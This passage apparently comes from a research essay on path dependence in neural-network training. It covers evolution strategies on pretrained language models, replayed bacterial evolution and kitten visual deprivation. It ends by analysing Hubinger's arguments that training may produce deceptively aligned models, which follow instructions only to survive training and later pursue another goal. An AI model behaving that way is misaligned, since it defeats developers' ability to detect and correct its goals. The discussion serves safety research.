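Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It draws thousands of random perturbations of the pretrained model, tests each on a small set of examples, keeps the best and has them vote on the answer to each new question. In tests on models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, covering mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, a vote of 50 models mostly matched or beat GRPO, PPO (another reinforcement-learning method) and ES for the same amount of training computation. Because of the vote, RandOpt needs 50 times as much computation as a single model to answer a question. Gan and Isola add that part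 of the gain on these benchmarks comes from better formatting of the answers, not better reasoning.

The improved models were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbed models on seven tasks and ranked them on each. To measure how much the rankings disagree, they subtracted the average correlation between tasks from 1. A value of 0 means the same perturbations are best at everything, and a value of 1 means success on one task doesn't predict success on another. The measure rose with model size. In large models, the perturbations that most improved performance on one task tended to reduce it on others.

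This matters for path dependence because a single round of guessing has no training path, but its result still depends heavily on the seed. Two seeds may produce models that are equally good at arithmetic, with one worse at chemistry and the other worse at programming. Voting should hide much of this variation because it averages over many specialists, and ES may average some of it away over hundreds of updates. An experiment could test whether ES does this by training models on one task with several seeds and then evaluating them on the other six.

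The perturbations, at 0.005, are larger than the random drift of about 0.003 that 1,000 ES steps should produce. Large models often keep or improve their abilities after random changes of this size, so ES runs that change the model in almost unrelated ways could plausibly all work well.

### A repeated version and an audit

In July 2026, the same two researchers made RandOpt into a repeated procedure, described in MIT's *Iterative RandOpt*. Each round makes perturbed copies of the current model, keeps the best ones and trains a single model to imitate their reasoning. The next round perturbs that new model. After four rounds, a 7-billion-weight OLMo model reached 92.87% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while ES levelled off just below 89% with the same amount of computation.

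The repeated version has a training path again, because the perturbations chosen in the first round affect where the second round searches. It also uses gradients, since the imitation step is supervised training. The reported result is a single score, with no spread between seeds. A simple test of steerability would be to change the noise in the first round, reuse the same noise in later rounds, and compare the final models on tasks other than mathematics.

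*Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* (Lžičař, presented at ICML 2026) found mixed evidence about how easy the good perturbations are to find. It tested the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on four separate portions of the Countdown task, comparing a search over the full set of perturbations with searches restricted to a few fixed combinations of eight perturbations. Each method had the same number of tests and had to choose its best model before seeing the test questions. The restricted searches did better on two portions and worse on the other two.

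The results depended on the method of choosing the winner. Choosing by test results gave better scores, but nobody could do that in practice. The experiment suggests that many different changes to a pretrained model have similar effects, which fits the explanation of Liang and colleagues and is a reason to expect different seeds to find different weights with similar scores. Lžičař concludes that the experiment doesn't support the existence of a unique set of useful directions, or the claim that one round of guessing is especially efficient.

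### What pretraining has already decided

All of these experiments start from a model pretrained with backpropagation on a large amount of text, so the similar rewards across ES runs could come from ES, the pretrained starting point, or both.

Gan and Isola provide some evidence for the role of pretraining in a small experiment. They searched 1,000 random perturbations of a network's weights for one that continued a given straight line well. Without pretraining, the perturbations hardly changed what the network did, and none was close to a good solution. After the network was pretrained to continue many kinds of simple curves, the perturbations produced many different continuations, including good ones. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network was already nearly perfect, and perturbations could not improve it.

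The same noise can thus produce three quite different results depending on the network's earlier training. The search found a good solution only where pretraining had put the weights near one. The number of copies that ES needs also suggests that its success depends heavily on pretraining. Earlier uses of ES on networks with a few million weights or fewer took 10,000 or more copies per step, according to Qiu and colleagues, while 30 are enough for pretrained models with billions of weights.

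Low variability in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about ES from scratch. The basin may be determined mostly during pretraining, while the network's main features form, whereas an ES run from random weights would still have several basins open to it. The random-search controllers of Mania and colleagues, which also started without pretraining, settled on different gaits depending on the seed.

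Starting from a pretrained model doesn't fully determine the outcome, however, since the BERT copies still ended in at least two basins. ES runs may also differ in important behavior that the training reward doesn't determine. Neither the conciseness reward nor the Countdown reward was designed to reveal such differences.

### Measuring the barrier

None of the results above is an error barrier between two finished ES models. They concern rewards, divergence from the original model and the sizes of weight changes, so they leave open whether separate runs stay in the same basin. An experimenter could adapt the procedure of Frankle and colleagues:

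1. Fine-tune one pretrained model twice with ES, using the same prompts but different noise seeds.
2. Measure the error barrier between the two results on the training task, on unrelated tasks and on ordinary text.
3. Repeat the test for two models fine-tuned with supervised SGD, two fine-tuned with GRPO, and one ES model paired with one SGD model.

Both runs start from the same weights and move only a short way from them, so their hidden units should still correspond and the reordering step is probably unnecessary. Averaging the weights of two ES models keeps the consistent part of their changes and partly cancels the independent random parts. By the drift calculation, the random change to each weight falls from about 0.003 to 0.002. In the hill model, this halves the damage from drift, so the averaged model should perform slightly better than either original. If it performs worse than both,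 the hill model is wrong and the runs have probably settled in different basins.

The test should include a task whose training data fit more than one rule. One could fine-tune on sentence pairs where both the shortcut and the correct rule give the right answer, as in the BERT experiment, and then test on pairs where only the correct rule works. The spread of scores across 100 seeds would show whether ES arrives at the same solution more consistently than gradient-based fine-tuning does.

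ES also makes early interventions unusually easy to study. A finished model is the pretrained model plus a weighted sum of noise vectors, and the program can regenerate each vector from its seed. A run of 1,000 steps with 30 copies can therefore be stored as a list of 30,000 seeds and rewards. The experimenter can repeat the run with the same noise but change the reward for the first 50 steps, for instance by also rewarding polite answers. Any difference in the finished model beyond numerical error would come from the early change. The experimenter can compare this difference with the one between two unaltered runs with different seeds.

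Separating the effect of pretraining from that of ES would require several pretrained models that differ only in their seed. The models of van der Wal and colleagues include ten seeds at each size. Running ES four times on each of the ten models of one size would show how much of the variation comes from pretraining and how much from the noise of fine-tuning. The largest models have 410 million weights, fewer than any Qwen model that Gan and Isola tested, so good perturbations may be rare near them and ES may need far more than 30 copies.

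## Evidence from replicated evolution and from developing brains

To separate the effect of a shared starting point from the effect of chance during a run, an experiment needs several starting points and several runs from each. Evolutionary biologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly with bacteria, to study what they call historical contingency. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the idea famous in 1989, when he asked whether replaying the tape of life would produce anything like today's living world, and doubted that it would.

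*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) reviews the small replays of evolution that biologists have since run. Blount, Lenski and Losos credit the philosopher John Beatty with noticing that Gould's question has two versions. One is whether life could turn out differently after restarting from identical conditions, which concerns run-to-run variability. The other is whether it would turn out differently if some detail at the start were changed, which is closer to steerability. Evidence from developing brains bears mainly on the second version. Brain connections change largely by local rules, and experimenters have deliberately altered what young animals see.

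### Twelve populations from one clone

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day the experimenters move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold (about 6.64 doublings). Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can revive later. The bacteria don't exchange genes and the populations never mix, so the setup resembles a genetic algorithm (GA) without crossover, run with twelve random seeds.

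Over more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness, which the experimenters measure by competing evolved bacteria against their ancestor. Beneficial mutations accumulated in many of the same genes across populations, but the exact DNA changes were rarely the same. Half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. Most populations reached very similar fitness, though small differences persisted.

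*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that after 2,000 generations on glucose, changes in fitness varied a hundred times as much between populations on maltose and lactose as on glucose. The BERT copies of McCoy and colleagues showed the same pattern, agreeing closely on the training task and differing widely elsewhere. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species and found this pattern common. Populations usually resembled each other most in fitness, less in other traits and least in their genes.

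Two differences from neural networks affect these comparisons. Genes keep their identity, so biologists can compare two populations gene by gene, whereas hidden units must first be matched. The bacterial populations are also much larger, with about five million cells surviving each daily transfer, while a GA may keep 20 parents. By chance alone, the lines of descent of 20 parents merge within a few dozen generations, but those of five million would take millions of generations. Chance in the bacteria therefore acts mainly through which mutations arise and whether they survive while they are still rare. In a small GA, chance also removes whole lines of descent, so its runs could differ more than the bacteria did.

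### Adaptation, chance and history

Travisano and colleagues (1995) used these populations to measure how much the outcome of evolution depends on a population's history. They took one clone from each population after 2,000 generations on glucose, started three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose. The clones began with very different fitness on maltose, because none had evolved on it and each had a different history.

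The analysis splits the result into three parts. Let $y_{ijk}$ be the $k$-th measurement of a trait in the $j$-th population descended from clone $i$:

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+H_i+C_{ij}+e_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $H_i$ is what all populations from clone $i$ have in common, $C_{ij}$ is peculiar to one population, and $e_{ijk}$ is measurement error. Adaptation is the change in $\mu$ over the second phase. History is the variance of $H$, and chance is the variance of $C$. The spread among populations with the same founder gives the chance variance directly. The founders' averages also contain some chance, because each is an average over only a few populations, so with $n$ populations per founder and negligible measurement error,

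$$\sigma_H^2=\mathrm{Var}(\text{founder averages})-\frac{\sigma_C^2}{n}$$

Suppose four founders each give rise to three populations, the averages for the founders are 70, 74, 78 and 82, and the variance among populations with the same founder is 4. The variance of the four averages is 26.7, and subtracting the 4/3 expected from chance leaves 25.3. The standard deviation due to history is then about 5 points, and the standard deviation due to chance is 2.

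In the actual experiment, selection on maltose made fitness converge rapidly, whichever clone a population came from. Cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness, depended more on history and chance.

Several later experiments also found that fitness converged while the populations' genes still reflected their histories. A study of 230 yeast strains, bred from two very different parents, found that later adaptation tended to erase their differences. However, two closely related genotypes of a virus kept distinctly different capacities for further adaptation. Blount and colleagues conclude that convergence is weaker among populations that have been separated longer or have diverged in more different environments.

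Blount argues that replicates can also agree because of their shared history, which can leave the ancestor few ways to evolve. Agreement is therefore evidence for selection over history only if the repeated outcome is the fittest one available or if the replicates cover every outcome the environment allows. The same problem affects the results from evolution strategies (ES) on pretrained language models, because all the runs that agreed had the same ancestor.

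### The same design for evolved networks

The two-phase design needs little change for an evolutionary method that trains networks:

1. Train twelve networks on task A from the same initial weights, each with its own noise seed.
2. Make three copies of each finished network and train every copy on task B with fresh noise.
3. At the start and end of task B, measure the reward, and also things that the reward doesn't determine, such as answers to unfamiliar inputs.
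4. Compute adaptation, chance and history for each measurement.

With a GA, the experimenter should fill each new population with copies of a single network, as Travisano and colleagues did with clones. Otherwise the second phase starts with a mixture of networks, and the effects of selection among them would be attributed to chance. Repeating the procedure with SGD would provide a control.

In the two-weight network, under an ideal ES with perturbations of size 0.1, differences in the founders' layer imbalance halve every 35 time units, so the history variance falls by three quarters in that time. Networks would rarely switch between branches of solutions, so almost all the variance in branch would come from history. For a weight with no effect on the reward, the history variance never shrinks, but random changes accumulate until the variance due to chance is larger. History can therefore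 account for a small share of the variance either because training removed the founders' differences or because random changes added more variance. Only the absolute variances distinguish the two cases.

Twelve founders give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation of the founder averages. If those averages are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate. The design above also measures only the lasting effect of early chance. To measure steerability, the experimenter could train half of the founders on a different first task, as biologists have also done. Lengthening the first phase would test whether networks that have diverged for longer converge less, as bacteria seem to.

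### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

The medium in Lenski's experiment contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, in molar terms, but *E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present. Shortly before generation 31,500, cells in one of the twelve populations began to grow weakly on citrate. After generation 33,000, cells that used citrate much better took over most of that population, which grew several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after more than 65,000 generations. One success in twelve is compatible with a probability of anywhere from about 0.2% to 38% that a population evolves the ability.

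The ability to use citrate might have needed only a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* by reviving frozen clones from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. If the first explanation were right, clones from every period should be equally likely to produce citrate users.

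In replays started from 16 time points, only clones from generation 20,000 onwards again evolved the ability to use citrate. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, which puts the ancestor's rate below about one in 2.8 trillion cells with 95% confidence. He also found none among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced significantly more citrate users, but the mutation remained very rare. The earlier history made the outcome more likely but not certain.

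The genetics fits this account. The decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, which put an unused citrate transporter gene under the control of a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Extra copies of this arrangement later strengthened the ability to use citrate.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that citrate use took so long to evolve as much because of competition as because of mutation. According to the 2018 review, citrate use was slightly beneficial even in the ancestor, but early on, rare citrate users would have lost to cells with much better mutations for growing on glucose. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful for a time. Further mutations made it slightly beneficial again, and by then the strongest competition had ended, so the weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

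Minnich and Hovde, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the importance of this history. They argue that Lenski's strain lacks a working copy of a key gene, and predict that with another strain, K12, all twelve flasks would probably have evolved citrate use quickly. If they are right, the result would depend on the choice of ancestor, much as a network's outcome can depend on its initial weights, but that wouldn't explain why later clones of Lenski's strain did better than earlier ones.

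Other replays show that fitness partway through a run can be a poor predictor of which lineage will win. In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four early clones from another of the twelve populations. The two whose descendants eventually took over were significantly less fit than the two whose lines later died out. When they replayed evolution many times from all four, the eventual winners tended to prevail because they were more likely to acquire further mutations of large benefit. A GA that keeps only its top 20 networks might discard such a line before its advantage appeared.

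### Innovations in an evolution strategy

The citrate users took over because a single cell could pass on its whole genome. A GA also copies a successful network intact, but ES does not. Take the settings of Qiu and colleagues, with 30 copies, noise of size 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0005, and suppose that one copy finds a new behaviour and earns a reward while the other 29 earn nothing. After rescaling, the successful copy has a reward of about 5.4. The parent then moves along that copy's noise vector by

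$$\frac{0.0005}{30}\times 5.4\approx 0.00009$$

which is 9% of the distance to the copy. If the behaviour appears only close to the copy, the next generation will probably lose it. We should therefore expect rare discoveries to shape the history of a GA more than that of an ES, which responds to improvements that many perturbations share.

Even a GA that only adds a little Gaussian noise to every weight has no close equivalent of the citrate mutation, which copied a working part of the genome into a new setting in one step and left the rest unchanged. Methods such as NEAT, which add new connections by mutation, are somewhat closer to biology.

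The replay method transfers easily to these networks. Random search sometimes produced a humanoid that hopped on one leg. An experimenter could save the weights from such a run at regular intervals, restart each saved version 20 times with new noise, and count how often hopping returns. A steady frequency would mean hopping could have arisen at any point. A sudden rise would show when the run became likely to end in hopping, and the changes around that point would be the ones to examine. Such replays extend the copying experiment of Frankle and colleagues because they can also show when a rare outcome becomes likely.

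### Replays inside a computer

Digital organisms resemble neural networks more than bacteria do. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes Avida, the most widely used system of this kind. Each organism is a program that copies itself one instruction at a time, and a copying error replaces an instruction with a random one. The programs compete for memory and processor time, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide in advance which ones survive.

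Yedid and Bell (2002), as summarised by Blount, found that digital organisms with no prior history evolved into many different well-adapted end states, which were not repeatable even in an extremely simple environment. As the organisms accumulated history, they became more constrained to particular end states. The possible end states of Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers narrowed in a similar way during training.

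In the citrate replays, by contrast, a longer evolutionary history made a new outcome reachable. A single run can lose some possible outcomes and gain others, because each accepted change alters the probabilities of later ones. Restarting a run from only one checkpoint therefore can't show whether the range of reachable outcomes is narrowing or widening.

### Closing one eye

In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens, for example by stitching the eyelid, and reopened it a month or more later. They then recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1). *Neural circuits for binocular vision* describes their scale, which sorts neurons into seven groups, from those that respond only to the eye on the opposite side of the head to those that respond only to the eye on the same side. In normal cats, the vast majority of neurons respond to both eyes.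 *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* gives the results for three kinds of early deprivation:

| What the kittens experienced | What neurons in V1 responded to |
|---|---|
| one eye closed from birth | over 98% did not respond to the eye that had been closed |
| both eyes closed from birth | more than half still responded to both eyes |
| eyes covered alternately | nearly all responded to only one eye |

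The kittens' vision through the reopened eye was profoundly impaired. *Against cortical reorganisation* reports that the same closure had far less effect in adult cats, while *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult* reports no detectable effect. The kittens became susceptible suddenly, near the start of the fourth week of life, and stayed highly susceptible until some time between the sixth and eighth weeks. Their susceptibility then declined and was gone after the third month.

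Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the two eyes compete for neurons, because closing both eyes did less damage than closing one. The linear network of Kleinman and colleagues would behave similarly, since blocking both pathways gives neither a head start. But Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, argue that only part of the visual system depends on this competition. In mice, the response to the opposite-side eye fell by the same amount whether the experimenters closed that eye alone or both eyes. The same-side eye develops later, and its connections depend on what both eyes see. Hubel and Wiesel's scale measures the balance between the eyes, so it can miss a loss that affects both equally.

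This evidence supports steerability, because it shows that a deliberate early change can have a lasting effect that the same change made later does not. It provides little information about run-to-run variability, because researchers can't raise the same kitten twice. Similarity between normal animals wouldn't settle that question either, because genes determine much of the layout. In mice raised in the dark, responses to the opposite-side eye continue to mature, so a good part of the circuit doesn't depend on learning from images.

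### A clock or a consequence of learning

A sensitive window can close for two reasons. The animal's genes may lower plasticity at a certain age, as an engineer may lower a learning rate on a schedule. Or learning may bring the network to a state that later experience cannot easily change. Achille and colleagues found a critical period in artificial networks trained with a constant learning rate, so the second explanation is enough for those networks. In animals, experimenters can test between the two explanations by trying to reopen the window.

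Researchers opened a new critical period in adult mice by transplanting young inhibitory cells, which control how strongly neighbouring neurons fire, into V1. It opened about 34 days later, when the transplanted cells had reached the age at which the animal's own inhibitory cells are thought to open the normal critical period. The adult cortex became sensitive again despite having learned from a lifetime of vision, and the age of the new cells determined when. In other experiments, removing a receptor called NgR1 from one layer of the cortex was enough to keep plasticity at juvenile levels in adult mice.

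These results are good evidence that low plasticity, and not only the state the cortex has learned, protects it in adulthood, but they don't show that a clock is the whole explanation. Gorzek and Trachtenberg doubt that the maturation of inhibitory cells opens the normal window. They suggest instead that the transplanted cells lose their input when an eye closes, which briefly lets the surrounding neurons fire more freely and rewire. They also describe how visual experience gradually removes the receptors that keep synapses from the visual thalamus to the cortex plastic. Experience therefore lowers the learning rate of the connections it shapes. Neither plain SGD nor the simple form of ES has such a mechanism, so animal critical periods shouldn't be read as predictions about them.

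The reopening experiments suggest a test for networks trained with local rules. After a network's sensitive period has passed, one could raise its learning rate to the initial level, blur its images for a while, then return to sharp images and compare its final error with that of a network given the higher rate but no blur. If the blur again does lasting harm, the drop in learning rate had protected the network. If it doesn't, the network's weights protect it, and the sensitive period results from what it learned first.

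## What each view predicts about the goals of such learners

Early experience can fix which eye a kitten's neurons respond to. The corresponding question for AI safety is whether early training fixes the goal a network ends up pursuing. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) answers this question separately for high and low path dependence. Hubinger thought both were plausible and leaned slightly towards low path dependence. His arguments concern gradient descent, but only some steps in them depend on a gradient.

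### Two arguments for one conclusion

A deceptively aligned model does well in training only because this helps it reach some other goal later. It might pursue gold coins, understand that its developers will keep it only if it follows instructions, and so follow instructions until it is free to collect coins. During training it behaves exactly like a model with the goal its developers intended, so behavioural tests can't distinguish the two. Which one emerges depends on the inductive bias of the training process.

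Hubinger assumes training so thorough that a model can do well only if it fully understands the developers' goal. He compares three kinds of model that meet this condition. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it, so it contains only a pointer to their goal. A deceptively aligned model has a different goal and uses its understanding of theirs to get through training.

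If path dependence is high, we have to look at how a model could become each kind, how many changes this takes, and how much each change improves performance. All three paths start with proxies, which are goals or habits that correlate with success in training. In one experiment, for example, an agent trained on a game where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to run right instead of to get the coin.

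A model becomes internally aligned only if its proxies become perfect before it learns how its training works. He thinks this is unlikely because better proxies and better knowledge of the world both bring diminishing returns, so gradient descent should improve them together. The model would then understand its training while its proxies are still poor.

Gradient descent can close this gap by replacing the proxies with a pointer to the developers' goal, which makes the model corrigibly aligned. But the right pointer is hard to specify. He compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which may not be its mother. Each mistake in the pointer lowers performance, and correcting them all takes many steps.

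The path to deception is shorter. Gradient descent only has to extend the model's existing proxy goals, for example from wanting coins in this episode to wanting coins forever. The model can then work out that it should cooperate for now, and its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows. After that, it scores the same whether it cares about coins, stamps or paper clips. Apart from any penalty on the weights, nothing in training changes its goal, and he describes the proxies as having crystallised.

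If path dependence is low, the route training takes doesn't matter and we only have to compare the finished models. Hubinger compares internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models, dividing each into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its objective. All three need about the same knowledge and planning, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify the objective. An internally aligned model has to store the developers' whole goal, a corrigibly aligned one needs an adequate pointer to that goal, and a deceptive one can use any simple long-term goal. Suppose that these take 500, 60 and 50 bits, and that each extra bit halves a model's chances. Training would then produce the deceptive model about 1,000 times as often as the corrigible one.

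A bias towards fast computation would favour the aligned models, because a deceptive model has to work out each time that it should cooperate. But he expects a strong speed bias to make models generalise badly, so he concludes that deception is more likely whether path dependence is high or low.

The two cases still call for different precautions. If path dependence is high, developers can inspect the model's proxy goals early, before it can hide anything, and correct them. Correcting a model that is already deceptive would be harder, because training would more easily make it slightly more cautious than replace its goal.

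### Objections to both arguments

In a comment on Hubinger's post, Robert Kirk doubted that extending a goal to the long term is a small change. He argued that the model must first be able to represent and plan for the long term, and that some proxies make sense only at one point in a task, such as starting to wrap up the work near the end. Less capable models might therefore become aligned before they are capable of deception.

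Kirk also questioned whether a gap would develop between understanding and proxies. If the proxies use the same internal concepts as the rest of the model's knowledge, the two should improve together. He made a similar objection to the simplicity argument. A deceptive model also needs to represent the developers' goal and have some way to refer to it. An aligned model could use the same reference as its objective, so neither would be much simpler than the other.

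Another commenter, David Johnston, asked whether the first argument involves path dependence at all. As he read it, each step lowers the loss on all the training data, and training never moves a model between states of equal loss. The same data would then produce the same sequence of steps whatever its order. Having many perfect solutions does not by itself create path dependence, because training could always go to the same preferred one. Path dependence needs something that differs between runs and affects which solution they reach. In the learners considered here, this could be the feedback matrices, the noise or the founders of a population.

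In the wider discussion of path dependence, one commenter expected the main safety-relevant source to be a model's influence on its own training data. Models normally have this influence in reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions determine what it experiences next, but not when they learn to predict a fixed text. For example, a simulated humanoid that hops early on will mostly collect experience of hopping, whichever rule updates its weights. On this account, whether a network learns from its own movements or from a fixed set of labelled images could matter more than whether it is trained with SGD or ES.

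Another comment on Hubinger's post points out that today's models are pretrained on a large amount of human text and then trained further, so their earliest goals may come from pretraining. If so, a model fine-tuned with ES would inherit those goals, and studying it would show little about how ES itself forms goals.

### Which steps need a gradient

Four steps in the first argument concern the path: proxies form early, proxies and knowledge improve together, a brief change turns proxies into long-term goals, and success then keeps those goals from changing. The claims below about other learners are inferences from the results above, since none of the experiments described so far has tested the goals of evolved or locally trained networks in this way.

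Any learner that responds to a score or an error can acquire proxy goals, because a habit that usually earns reward does so whether or not training computes a gradient. A three-factor rule with a reward signal could therefore acquire them. A two-factor Hebbian rule uses neither a score nor an error, so it has no tendency towards the goals that a reward would favour.

The claim that proxies and knowledge improve together fits ES on average, because an ideal ES with small perturbations follows the gradient. But ES compares only the total scores of its perturbed copies. A proxy's error in one case out of a thousand barely changes those scores, and the effects of the other random changes may hide the difference. ES should therefore make large improvements in about the same order as SGD but take longer to correct rare mistakes in a proxy.

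A genetic algorithm selects whole networks. Suppose one network navigates well but pursues the wrong object in rare cases, while another pursues the right object but navigates badly. The algorithm favors the first because it scores higher, and its offspring inherit both its skill and its proxy goal. The proxy goal can therefore spread through the population even if it doesn't improve scores.

Feedback alignment (FA) may make early proxies less dominant. If two proxies compete like the pathways in Kleinman and colleagues' linear model, a head start matters much less under FA than under gradient flow.

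Whether a learner can take the short step to a long-term goal depends on how gradual the step is. Hubinger described a similar change, in which a pointer replaces proxies, as continuous, with a new circuit slowly taking over from the old ones. ES could make a gradual change like that. But it would probably lose a goal that appeared suddenly in a single perturbed copy, whereas a GA could copy that network whole.

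Whether a successful goal freezes depends most on the learner. SGD stops changing a weight that no longer affects the loss on any example, except through any weight penalty. ES keeps changing such weights at random, and mutations in a GA have a similar effect. If a deceptive model needs some long-term goal to behave well, but no particular one, training with ES or a GA would preserve the presence of a long-term goal but let its content drift.

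Under FA, a goal is guaranteed to stop changing only once the network makes no error on any example, because until then FA can change weights that the average gradient would not. Under a two-factor Hebbian rule, the goal could keep changing even if the network performed perfectly.

### Predictions for each learner

The table applies these steps to four questions. The rows for SGD follow Hubinger's two arguments and the earlier post by Hebbar and Hubinger. The other rows are inferences.

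| View and learner | Does an early proxy persist? | Do seeds or laboratories diverge? | Does a mid-training check stay valid? | Does an early intervention stick? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, SGD | yes, especially once it stops affecting the score | yes, so laboratories must copy each other's procedure closely | mostly | yes |
| High, ES (inference) | a goal persists, but its content may drift | yes, even from the same initial weights | for the kind of goal more than for its content | yes if it changes the basin; small changes blur |
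| High, GA (inference) | yes, if the surviving founder had it | yes between populations, little within an old one | only after one line of descent has taken over | yes if it changes the scoring rule, rarely if it changes one network |
| High, DFA (inference) | yes, if the feedback favours it | mainly if their feedback matrices differ | less reliable before the weights align with the feedback | less than under SGD, unless it changes the feedback |
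| Low, SGD | no | no | no | no |
| Low, other learners (inference) | no, given enough training | only if their inductive biases or feedback matrices differ | no | no |

Under low path dependence, different learners can still reach different outcomes because their inductive biases can differ. Hubinger cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence. In grokking, a network trained on arithmetic performs badly on new examples for a long time and then switches to the exact method. A member of his audience reported that grokking did not happen when researchers removed the penalty on large weights. In the two-weight network, the smoothing in ES acts as a penalty of the same kind, and larger perturbations make the penalty stronger. ES with large perturbations may therefore be a good place to look for low path dependence.

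The same table suggests a check for each learner. For ES, an experimenter should measure goals repeatedly, since they could change after an early measurement even if the score stays level. For a GA, it also helps to record ancestry, because when several lines of descent remain, the best network at an early check may belong to a line that later dies out.

### Ten runs and two goals

Suppose an engineer trains an agent ten times to reach a yellow line. Colour and shape predict the reward equally well, so the agent can learn to pursue either yellow objects or lines of any colour. She then offers it a yellow gem and a red line and records which one it approaches.

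The possible outcomes are easy to calculate in a small linear network with one pathway for colour and one for shape. Each pathway has an input weight and an output weight, and the network adds the two pathways' outputs. Let $K_c$ be the product of the weights in the colour pathway and $K_s$ the product in the shape pathway. Training only requires $K_c+K_s$ to equal the right total $S$. In the test, the agent approaches the yellow gem if $K_c$ is larger than $K_s$.

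As in the two-weight network, the sum $u$ of the two weights in a pathway grows at a rate $ru$ under gradient flow, but here both pathways share the error $r$. The difference between the weights shrinks at the same rate. From small initial weights, $K$ therefore ends close to $u^2/4$, and the two sums keep their initial ratio:

$$\frac{K_c}{K_s}\approx\left(\frac{u_c(0)}{u_s(0)}\right)^2$$

Under direct feedback alignment (DFA), let $B_c$ and $B_s$ be the fixed feedback weights and let $T$ be the error added up over training. Starting from almost zero, a pathway's input weight becomes $BT$ and its output weight becomes $BT^2/2$, so $K=B^2T^3/2$. The value of $T$ is the same for both pathways, which gives

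$$\frac{K_c}{K_s}\approx\left(\frac{B_c}{B_s}\right)^2$$

The feedback weights take the place of the initial weights in the formula. The ten runs vary in the same way whichever set the engineer draws from a bell curve centred on zero. In about 41% of runs, one pathway supplies more than 90% of the total. In another 41%, neither supplies more than 80%, so the agent's preference is mixed.

Now suppose all ten DFA runs share feedback weights of 2 for colour and 1 for shape. Colour supplies about 80% of the total in every run, and all ten agents approach the gem. Initial weights of about 0.01 would typically shift that share by only a couple of percentage points. Swapping the two feedback weights would make all ten agents approach the line instead.

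In a genetic algorithm, each founder may lean towards colour or shape, and chance determines which founders' descendants survive. With 20 parents and no differences in score, the probability that two members still descend from different founders is $(1-\tfrac1{20})^G$ after $G$ generations, which is 36% after 20 generations and 0.6% after 100. Ten members of one old population should therefore share a goal, but ten populations with separate founders can have different goals.

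For comparison, the table includes a learner with low path dependence, whose chance of reaching a given solution halves with each extra bit of that solution's complexity. The rows for SGD, DFA with redrawn feedback and separate GA populations assume an even chance of either goal.

| Training | What decides the goal | Expected split over ten | Chance that all ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | initial weights | 5 to 5 | 0.2% |
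| DFA, shared feedback | the one feedback draw | 10 to 0, either way | close to 100%, unless the feedback weights are nearly equal |
| DFA, redrawn feedback | each run's feedback | 5 to 5 | 0.2% |
| GA, ten separate populations | which founder's line survives | 5 to 5 | 0.2% |
| GA, ten members of one old population | a common ancestor | 10 to 0, either way | close to 100% |
| Low-path learner, one goal simpler by 10 bits | simplicity | 10 to 0 | 99% |
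| Low-path learner, one goal simpler by 1 bit | simplicity and chance | about 7 to 3 | 1.7% |

An expected split of 5 to 5 is an average. Ten fair choices produce exactly that split about 25% of the time, and a split between 3 to 7 and 7 to 3 about 89% of the time.

If all the networks learn the same goal, the cause could be low path dependence, shared feedback or common descent. To find out which, the engineer could train DFA networks with five draws of the feedback weights and two sets of initial weights for each draw. If the feedback determines the goal, both networks in every pair will learn the same one. If the initial weights determine it, there is only a 1 in 32 chance that all five pairs will match. For a GA, she should start each population from different founders.

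A mixed result is also ambiguous, because a learner whose end state depends only on complexity can still split 7 to 3 between two goals that are nearly equally simple. An early intervention is a better test. The experimenter could reward the agent for approaching yellow objects of any shape during the first few steps, then return to the original task. If this changes the final split, the end state depends on the path.

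The example is limited because it separates colour from shape before training, which a real network would have to learn to do, and because it ignores minibatch noise. Deeper networks under gradient flow would also produce fewer mixed preferences, because a head start matters more in them. In Refinetti and colleagues' calculations, degeneracy breaking selects among solutions that compute the same function, but in this example the solutions behave differently in the test. The prediction for DFA therefore goes beyond the evidence from those calculations.

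An ideal ES would match gradient flow in this network because its smoothing shrinks both pathways at the same rate. With a real ES, noise would also move the network along the line of perfect solutions, so an agent that leaned slightly towards colour could end up leaning towards shape without any change in its reward.

### A thousand agents in a maze

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes an experiment much like this one, but with gradient-based reinforcement learning only. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Di Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze generally preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

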